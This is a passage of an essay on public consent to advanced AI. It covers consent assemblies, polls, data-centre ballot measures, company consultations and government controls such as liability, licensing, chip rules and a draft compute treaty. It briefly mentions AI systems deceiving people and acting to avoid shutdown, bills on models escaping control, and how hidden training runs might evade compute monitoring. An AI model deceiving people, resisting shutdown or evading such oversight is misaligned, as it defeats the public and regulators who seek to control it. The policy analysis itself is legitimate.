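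A company seeking public buy-in could run an advertising campaign that produced a favorable poll result without telling people anything about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, remembers hearing colleagues there say, "We need to sell the public on AGI". A better test of buy-in would require people to learn about the risks before answering, and to give the same answer again some time later.

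### Consent assemblies

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that would meet part of this test. It was designed for decisions about personal data. Websites now ask each visitor to accept or reject tracking, and most people click without reading. Under the proposal, a "consent assembly" chosen by lot would study a request and decide for everybody.

A company or regulator would begin by explaining in writing what it wanted to do with people's data and why. The organisers, perhaps a data protection authority, would invite thousands of people at random. A second lottery among those who volunteered would pick a panel that resembled the population in age, sex, income and perhaps attitudes to privacy. Existing citizens' assemblies usually have between 30 and 200 members. The members would question the company, independent lawyers and engineers, then discuss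 the request in a meeting led by a neutral chair. They could accept it, accept it with conditions, or reject it. After a rejection, the company could submit a changed proposal to a new panel. A new panel would also meet whenever the technology or the law changed.

In one of the paper's invented examples, a start-up wants to train an image generator on photographs that people uploaded to several websites years ago. It can't ask everyone for permission, because some people have closed their accounts and many appear in photographs that friends posted. The panel, which includes people who never used the websites, refuses the request because its members think nobody could have agreed to this use before the technology existed. The example is a design exercise, so it shows only how an assembly might reason.

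Kyi and colleagues suggest that an assembly should pass on only those recommendations that at least 75% of its members support. This may be easier to achieve than it sounds, since they cite research on existing assemblies in which 90% of proposed policies had more than 70% support. But those assemblies could revise their proposals until most members were content. A panel that had to say yes or no to superintelligence might split 60 to 40, which would be neither consent nor refusal under a 75% rule. The default would then apply, as in the divided country.

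Letting a company ask again is sensible when it has changed its plans, but repeated requests can also win approval by chance. Suppose that 70% of the public would favour a system after hearing the evidence, which is short of the required 75%. A random panel of 100 would still reach 75% about one time in six. If the company could bring much the same proposal to five panels, it would have about a 59% chance of being approved at least once. A single approval might be enough to build something irreversible, whatever earlier panels had decided. Larger panels would reduce this risk, as would requiring two approvals in a row for an irreversible step.

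Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure would be slow, that companies might try to manipulate it, and that it takes some choice away from individuals. To reduce that loss of choice, they would let people opt out of an assembly's decision. This works for websites, which can stop collecting one person's data, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with superintelligence. An assembly on AI would therefore bind people who disagreed far more tightly than an assembly on data would. A hundred people chosen by lot would need further authority to do that, for example from a parliament or a referendum that adopted their conclusion.

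Dong and colleagues see their work as a complement to such assemblies. Discussion often brings people closer together, and where it doesn't, the members could rank the remaining options and say which they accept. A large enough and united minority on the panel could then block the option it most feared. The members would also have spent days learning what the options meant, which ordinary voters and poll respondents have rarely done.

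## What people have said in polls, votes and citizens' assemblies

In many polls over the past two years, most Americans have said that AI is developing too fast and that the government should do more to control it. The share who would stop anyone from building more advanced systems is less clear, because answers vary a good deal with the question.

### The poll behind the superintelligence statement

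When the Future of Life Institute published its statement against superintelligence, it also released a poll of 2,000 American adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to the firm's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The description included the view of many researchers that such systems could follow within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts, and ended with supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

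The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports as its main result that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. This figure combines 30% who chose "never" with about 34% who would allow it after proof of safety. An AI company could accept the second group's condition in principle while insisting that it can meet it.

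Only 5% wanted developers to build such systems "as quickly as possible". The institute describes this answer as support for the status quo, and its president, Max Tegmark, used it to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which Hardin quotes. But respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which describes the status quo at least as well. The two answers together got 16%. Opponents of the present course therefore outnumbered its supporters by four to one, which is a large majority but well below 95%.

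The pollsters also asked about several policies one at a time. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until safety is proven had 64%, so at least 37% of people must have supported both. Those answers can be consistent, since someone might want a pause followed by slow development, but we can't tell from them which policy these people would choose if they could have only one.

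### A poll in which AI came last

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the state's safety law for the largest AI developers. When he ran for Congress in 2026, a political fund that takes money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent more than $7.6 million against him. Money from Anthropic helped Bores's side, but he lost. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, describes Who Decides, a nonprofit he started in September that hopes to raise $30 million before the 2028 election.

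The new organisation commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters that month. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Half thought AI was moving too fast, but respondents ranked it last on a list of 13 issues they cared about.

Almost any decision-maker will look good compared with a Silicon Valley billionaire. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, people favoured international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies in fourth place. The two results could be consistent if people want voters to put scientists in charge. But citing only the comparison with billionaires may overstate how much people want to vote on AI.

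The low ranking is more believable because it is inconvenient for Bores. It also helps explain why politicians can ignore large majorities. If 65% of voters in a district want a limit on AI but only 1% would change their vote over it, their representative may reasonably worry more about a $7 million advertising campaign than about that 1%. Gioino compares this to gun control, where close to 90% of Americans support background checks but Congress still rarely acts.

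People who rarely think about a subject tend to have less settled opinions about it, so the wording of a question can sway them more. Only about half of the people in the Future of Life Institute's poll had often thought about AI's long-term effects. But people can care more about food prices and health care than about AI and still object when a few executives make decisions about AI without them.

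### How the question changes the answer

Several pollsters with no obvious stake in AI have asked about its pace. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports registered voters' views on the use of AI. For comparison, the table also includes a March poll of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), a firm that advises Democrats.

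| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| Ortutay and Sanders (AP-NORC) | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Fox News | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |

YouGov got a higher figure in May, when 71% said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The margin of error for a poll of 2,000 people is about two percentage points, but that covers only chance differences in who is sampled, not differences in wording, answer options or how pollsters find people. For example, if we leave out the 16% of Pew's respondents who weren't sure, 75% of the rest said "too fast", against 65% for AP-NORC. The two polls seem to agree almost exactly only when that 16% is included.

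Changes in opinion are easier to detect when the same pollster repeats the same questions. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October 2026, and *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that a larger share than before worried about AI moving too fast. Young adults accounted for much of the growing concern about AI's effects on education and the environment.

The choice of answers affects poll results most when the question is whether to stop AI development. The Future of Life Institute's poll found 64% support for an immediate pause, which was presented without alternatives. A year later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four choices about what American AI companies should do. Only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.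 Opinion had become more hostile to AI since the first poll, so support for stopping was probably lower because people could choose a milder option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

People seem more willing to oppose superintelligence in particular. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it. Opposition was weaker when the prospect seemed further away. In an early survey listed by AI Impacts, 31% of Americans supported developing machines better than the typical human at almost all economically relevant tasks, and 27% opposed it. The survey question described a less extreme technology, so changing opinions can explain only part of the difference.

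Pollsters can also get large majorities by offering a word that hardly anyone would reject. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 voters favoured "careful" development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll is more useful as evidence that the usual argument for speed, competition with China, did not persuade four-fifths of voters.

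A sponsor's influence is easiest to see in questions about trade-offs. In a question quoted in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, Blue Rose asked people to choose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose the workers. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that receives money from technology companies, called the poll a Democratic Party messaging document and noted that its last slide identifies the rhetoric that most increases support for Democrats.

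ITIF is right about that question, but the firm's plainer questions don't look biased against AI. Its 57% for "too fast" is the lowest in the table, and slightly more of its respondents were optimistic about AI's future (44%) than pessimistic (41%). Readers can therefore judge a sponsored poll question by question instead of rejecting it entirely. Another advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and tested whether changing the wording changed their answers. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no regulation. The group campaigns for such measures, but its conclusion fits the Quinnipiac and CBS results.

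Bores told Fortune that 80% of Americans want more regulation of AI. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it, according to Gioino. Even 53% of Republicans agreed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the sample as 1,330 adults, surveyed in February and March. Support reached 86% when Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development". People evidently prefer a specific safety rule to regulation in general.

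People are less sure who should make the rules. Quinnipiac found 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. But 63% of voters in the Fox News poll also lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. A public that trusts neither companies nor the government has not consented to the present arrangement in any ordinary sense, but has not agreed on a replacement.

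### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with about a third of people in the typical country and 16% in South Korea. A worldwide vote might therefore go better for AI companies than an American one, although people excited about chatbots may still not want anyone to build superintelligence.

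China matters most here because opponents of a slowdown so often mention it. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* notes that public survey data on Chinese views of AI are rare. It reports a survey of 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, the country's two leading universities. Of these students, 80% agreed that AI would do society more good than harm, and about 7% disagreed. They may one day run Chinese companies and ministries, but they are not typical citizens, and both universities have prominent AI programmes.

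However, the result is close to that of a 2022 Ipsos survey, in which 78% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in products that use AI. That suggests real enthusiasm for AI in China, at least among people whom online pollsters can reach. Neither survey included a question about whether anyone should build systems more capable than people, or whether ordinary Chinese people should have a say in it.

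### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters had also favoured limits in six local votes earlier that year.

| What voters did | Measures |
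|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, for example on large centres only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 |
| Required a public vote on big projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
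| Refused to rezone land for industry | 4 |
| Refused to add data centres to the permitted uses of a site | 1 |
| Rejected terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
| Rejected an extra review of industrial projects (the one exception) | 1 |

Nine of the 40 results against data centres were on non-binding questions. Many of the others were decisive. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) quotes an Ohio campaigner who named five places where restrictions passed with upwards of 70% of the vote. The places that voted were not a random sample, because people tend to organise a vote where a proposed data centre meets objections. But opposition extends well beyond them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new data centres.

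Trapnell says voters worry about water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local grids. Ruddock adds tax breaks, which are projected to cost Texas $3.3 billion, and quotes an organiser there who said that rural people resented seeing billions go to data centres while their schools closed. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports similar concerns in an earlier national poll, from March, in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use.

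These reasons would also apply to a data centre that only stored photographs. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over 500,000 gallons of water a day. A factory could exceed those limits, and a company could train a dangerous model in a data centre too small to reach them. None of the 41 measures was about what companies should use the computers for. People could vote for a ban even if they like using ChatGPT, or vote for a data centre's tax revenue even if they fear superintelligence.

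Some voters presumably wanted to object to AI itself, and a local data centre was the only part of it on their ballot. We can't tell from the results how many voted for that reason. The polls are therefore better evidence than the votes of whether the public wants advanced AI, even though voting takes more effort and has consequences.

The votes are better evidence that people will act when AI affects them directly. People can rank an issue last out of 13 in a national poll and still fill a town hall when it threatens to raise their electricity bills. Local votes could also slow AI even if nobody intends that. A company that one town refuses can usually build its data center in another, but the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for statewide pauses. If many states paused construction, computing power would become more expensive for every kind of AI.

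### What companies asked, and what they adopted

AI companies have run more careful consultations, which gave people time to consider a question. The best known is Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 consultation on Claude's constitution. About 1,000 participants, chosen to resemble the American population, used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with wide support and rewrote them as principles for a model.

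About half the ideas in this public constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the publicly guided model gave less biased answers about social groups. Anthropic kept that model for research, but it used one clause from the public constitution, on respect for disability rights, in training a model it released. *Democratic AI is Possible* counts this as a real influence on development, but it is a small one for a process that drew 38,252 votes.

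In 2023, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to invent ways of asking the public how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams had applied. One experiment tried to find wording for a policy on medical advice that Americans of different political views could all support. OpenAI had announced beforehand that the results would not bind it. It later set up a team to continue the work, and in 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. In response, it changed some passages of its published rules for models but not others.

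In October 2023, Meta gathered 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a community forum on AI chatbots. Researchers at Stanford University helped run the forum, which used a method called deliberative polling. Participants answered a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the questionnaire again. Most accepted that a chatbot could use their past conversations to improve its answers, as long as it told them. The forum gave Meta guidance on designing a chatbot, but the participants could not require Meta to follow it.

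*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale for measuring how much power such exercises hand over. It has six levels, loosely modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company decides alone | An executive writes the rules for a model |
| 1 | Inform the company's decision | Meta's community forums |
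| 2 | Write a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure set in advance | A public constitution with fixed rules for rejecting a clause |
| 3 | Make a binding decision | A public constitution that the company has promised to adopt |
| 4 | Make binding decisions whenever a set condition occurs | A vote that starts automatically before each release |
| 5 | Also decide when and how to hold such votes | A full system of checks and balances |

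By this measure, Anthropic's exercise was between level 0 and level 1. OpenAI's grants could be no higher than level 1, since OpenAI kept every decision. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on whether a post should stay on Facebook, because Meta has to comply. But the board's members are not representative of the public, and its advice on Meta's general policies is only level 1.

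The level also doesn't measure how important the decision is. A company could give the public complete control over its chatbot's tone of voice, at level 5, and keep the decision to build superintelligence at level 0. None of the exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta could have stopped a training run or delayed a release.

The Grove City rule arguably ranks higher than anything an AI company has tried, because a large enough project automatically triggers a binding public vote. It covers only land and utilities in one Ohio suburb, but it shows that a level 4 arrangement doesn't need new institutions or a company's goodwill. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests handing over more power when a decision affects outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting people. All three conditions apply far more strongly to superintelligence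 than to a chatbot's manners.

The same paper argues that companies should set up their own democratic processes because legislatures are slow and companies know more about their systems than legislators do. The point about speed is fair. But unless a company has legally bound itself to continue, it can end the process when the answers become inconvenient, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

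### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Governments and charities have held a few public assemblies on AI. These are independent of the companies but even further from the companies' decisions. In early 2024, Belgium's government invited 60 residents, chosen by lot, to spend three weekends discussing AI's place in Europe. They heard from experts and wrote recommendations for politicians. A smaller British panel, of 11 people, followed the events around the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and made recommendations. Both were level 1 exercises, and neither was asked to decide whether anyone should build advanced AI.

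Researchers can also brief many more people by questionnaire. The Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave 3,610 registered voters background on AI's uses and dangers before asking about proposals to regulate it. Briefing people this way produces better-considered answers than an ordinary poll and costs far less than bringing thousands of people together. However, respondents can't question whoever wrote the briefing or hear from strangers how a proposal would affect them, and a biased briefing would bias everyone in the same direction.

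A government could use existing methods to ask a citizens' assembly Lovely's question, whether to build advanced AI at all. It would have to choose that question and promise to act on the answer, but organisers have so far chosen easier questions.

### Whether the public knows enough

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues against letting uninformed people decide. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant on a whim, it would be wrong to enforce their verdict, because the defendant is entitled to a competent jury. Voters also impose their decisions on people by force. Brennan concludes that people are entitled to have political decisions made competently and in good faith, and that most voters know too little to do this.

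He thinks it is reasonable for voters not to study AI policy. Suppose a better policy would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter. Studying the question is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, so she spends her time on something else. Millions of people do the same, and so they vote on a subject they haven't studied.

The Future of Life Institute's poll gives Brennan some support. Just under half of respondents knew that AI systems could already deceive people, and even fewer knew that these systems could act to avoid being shut down. But people who knew less tended to trust the companies more. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how many of 16 questions about AI's present abilities they answered correctly. Among low scorers, 48% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79%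 of high scorers. Low scorers were also the only group whose first choice for making decisions about advanced AI was the companies building it.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because knowing that AI can deceive people raised a respondent's score. Someone who expects the worst of AI would get such questions right without knowing anything about it. Self-described experts were friendlier to the industry, with 46% supporting unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who worked in AI. They may know more, but many also have a salary at stake. So the poll can't show that learning about AI makes people oppose it, but it also doesn't support the idea that opposition comes mainly from ignorance.

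Brennan's argument also supports the companies less than it might seem to. He requires good faith as well as competence. A judge who owned shares in the defendant's business would have to withdraw from the case, however well she knew the law. AI executives know a great deal about AI, but they stand to gain enormously from one outcome. Brennan would give more power to knowledgeable voters, or let a council of experts veto bad laws, and neither proposal would leave the decision to the owners of the data centres.

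A citizens' assembly avoids some of the problem, because one member among 100 has a real chance of affecting the result and therefore a reason to study the issue. Brennan doubts that discussion helps much, and some research supports him, with groups of like-minded people adopting more extreme views after discussion. Organisers can reduce this risk by mixing the groups and giving them balanced evidence. In 2019, researchers brought about 500 American voters together for a long weekend in Texas to discuss five national issues. Republicans' support for taking fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, while Democrats became less supportive of some expensive new benefits. The views of a control group that stayed at home changed much less.

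That experiment showed that people will abandon a party position after hearing the evidence, which suggests that voters can learn, though it was not about AI and a change of mind is not necessarily an improvement. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a closer parallel, since its members learned enough about recombinant DNA to recommend rules for it. But these processes inform only the people who take part. When an assembly in Ontario recommended a new voting system in 2007, 63% of the province's voters rejected it, and many of them had heard little about the assembly's reasons.

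Another reply is that the public can decide what AI is for without knowing how it works. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed that citizens choose society's aims and specialists work out the means. For AI, voters could decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept, whether they want an economy that needs human workers, and which decisions a person must always make.

In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each met for five days to consider whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations mattered at least as much in hiring and criminal justice. The jurors did not need to know how to build these systems to answer the question, and engineers' technical knowledge would not have given them a special claim to answer it for the jurors.

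Aims and means are harder to separate when the facts are in dispute. If voters set a limit of one chance in 10,000 that a new system kills everyone, somebody has to estimate the chance, and experts' estimates for advanced AI differ by far more than that. Voters would also need a way to tell whether the specialists had kept to the limit, which would mean little if the only people able to check it worked for the company that wanted to release the system.

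## How governments can change which AI gets built

Voters who want slower or safer AI won't get it until someone with legal power makes a company change a decision. Usually, voters elect legislators, the legislators pass a law that gives an agency money or powers, and the agency uses them on a reluctant company. Any of these steps can fail. The law also has to apply to the right decision. A measure that changes what companies use AI for may have no effect on how fast they develop it, and a government can own an AI developer without limiting what it builds.

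### Grants and taxes

A legislature that wants better tools for nurses, or more research on AI safety, can fund them. An agency then chooses projects, and some researchers work on those instead of something else. Public funding is most useful for work that no company could sell, such as ways to check what a rival's data centre is doing. But an extra $3 billion a year would be a very large research programme and still only about 1% of private investment in American AI. Companies can also hire the researchers afterwards, and published discoveries most help whoever has the most chips to use them.

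Taxes reach more firms than grants do. Daron Acemoglu and two other economists estimated in 2020 that American taxes took more than 25% of income from labour but only about 5% of income from equipment and software. If a worker and a program cost the same before tax, a firm would therefore choose the program. The theory of directed technical change predicts that bringing the two rates closer together would make it more profitable to invent tools that assist workers. Officials would not have to decide which software is "pro-worker". The change would also discourage some worthwhile automation, and it would hardly affect a company that automates its own research to build a better model.

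A constant tax on the computing power that companies use for research would delay them only briefly if the amount they can buy is growing quickly. Suppose a company has a fixed research budget that, without the tax, would buy three times as much computing each year as the year before. A 20% tax leaves it with 1 ÷ 1.2, or 83%, of the computing it would have had, and at that rate of growth it makes up the difference in two months. A 100% tax halves its computing and delays it by less than eight months. The government would have to keep raising the tax to keep slowing the company.

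### Public ownership

In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a publicly funded language model, along with its training data and code. Switzerland's government can influence what such a model is for in a way it can't with Claude. However, Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, and a public developer on Anthropic's scale would need commitments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a developer would also leave private companies free to carry on.

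A government could instead take a stake in an existing company. In 2025, the United States obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could include a veto over training runs. That would limit what the company could build, but the official who held the veto would answer to the president, and voters might never learn how the official used it. Ownership also gives a government reasons to want the product. The United States owned the entire project that built the atomic bomb, and its citizens had no say in it.

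### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives developers a reason to spend more on safety or drop a product, partly because insurers charge more for dangerous systems. It fails when the damage would be greater than the company could pay.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts charge companies extra for accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which no company could pay for, and a one in ten chance of causing a small accident through the same fault. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. If a court would add $10 billion to the damages for the small accident, the company has a 10% chance of paying that amount, so it faces the same $1 billion expected cost before it releases anything. However, a court would have to estimate the one in 1,000 chance, and experts disagree enormously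 about such estimates. The scheme also has no effect if the disaster comes without a smaller accident first.

One of more than a dozen AI bills that California legislators introduced on 7 December 2026 would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). An executive who might go to prison has a strong reason to be careful, since prison is harder than a fine to treat as a business expense. But if hundreds of people worked on a model, prosecutors may struggle to show whose decision let it escape.

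### Permission before building

A licensing requirement can limit what anyone builds, because a company has to satisfy an official before it can continue. Under liability law, a company can build without that approval and may have to pay later for any harm. No American law yet requires a licence to train an advanced model.

A licensing law has to define which models need permission. People are mainly worried about what a model can do, but nobody can test that before the model is trained. The amount of computing in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic), is easy to estimate beforehand but is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities. A sensible law would probably use computing to decide who must apply, then require tests at intervals during training. The agency would still need staff who understood the tests, and most of those people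 work for AI companies.

Existing state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it writes that framework itself and may change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

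New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. The bill that the legislature originally passed would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was the part of the bill that could have stopped a release, and it was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

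Illinois's SB 315 will also require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, a first among the states according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors can check whether a company is following its framework, but they can't order it to adopt a stricter one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's commitments. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and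 police yourselves." That description is fair as long as the accord remains voluntary, but the White House was considering turning it into binding regulation, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026).

Two of California's new bills go much further. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), one of them, AB 1, would make developers assess and address severe threats both before using a model internally and before releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would oversee the largest developers, and the governor's Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, sums up the bill as SB 53 with evaluators inside the companies and "actual enforcement".

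SB 27 mainly addresses the speed of AI development. Developers would publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divided their computing between research, customers and reducing risk. The same state office could limit the computing they devote to frontier research, require a minimum share of computing for reducing risk, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research.

A limit on the share of a company's computing used for research loosens as the company grows. If a company has 100 units of computing and uses 60 for research, a 40% limit would cut its research to 40 units. But if it then signed up more customers and expanded to 150 units, it could use 60 for research again, so the limit would have delayed it only until it grew. A company with many customers would also be allowed to do more research than a rival with few. An absolute limit would avoid this, but officials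 would have to choose a number and revise it as algorithms improved.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it can do to development |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Makes companies disclose their plans and keep to them |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Makes companies disclose their plans and report incidents sooner |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in 2027, with audits from 2028 | Adds outside audits to disclosure |
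| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Adds audits and board oversight, with no legal penalty |
| US chip rule | In force | Can slow companies based in China and some other countries |
| AB 1 (California) | Introduced | Could suspend training, use or release |
| SB 27 (California) | Introduced | Could slow research and the internal use of new models |

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package also includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. If these bills pass, California will go from asking companies what they are doing to being able to stop them. But an agency whose director the governor appoints would set each limit without a public vote, so a voter who thought a limit too loose could only try to elect a different governor.

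### Controlling the chips

Of the measures in the table that are in force, only the US chip rule of 19 November 2026 can clearly change what somebody builds. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Anyone who supplies chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

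The rule seems likely to work at least partly. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. But a seller who doesn't know who the final customer is may not need a licence, and a company can divide its computing among data centres that appear separate. The rule counts linked data centres together, but this helps only if officials can find the links.

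The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions on American technology, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. It doesn't limit what American companies build with the same chips. It also formally removed an unenforced Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, so the government is consulting people on a decision it has already made.

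The chip rule is good evidence that a government can influence AI development outside its borders. It applies to American-controlled chips wherever they are, even when a foreign company builds them into its own machines. Officials could use the same power to enforce an international limit on everyone, including American companies, though a rival would have good reason to distrust them if they exempted American companies.

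### What a treaty would have to control

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper describes how such a limit might work. Its draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

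This is a low ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Switzerland's Apertus would also be over the limit. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Companies could keep running the models they already had. They could also develop specialised AI, such as systems for self-driving cars, but not new general models of this size.

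Governments would have to find the world's advanced chips before they could check how companies were using them. The draft would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers, spying and surprise inspections. Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit makes sense because it would slow down hidden training runs. If each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them need 18 days to do 10²² operations, but about five years to do 10²⁴. Someone cheating with so few chips could therefore train small models unmonitored but would struggle to train a large one in secret. With the 760 chips in the American rule, 10²⁴ operations would take under six weeks.

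Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. If they keep cutting the computing a model needs by two-thirds each year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the ceiling in a little over four years. A single discovery can shorten that time. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

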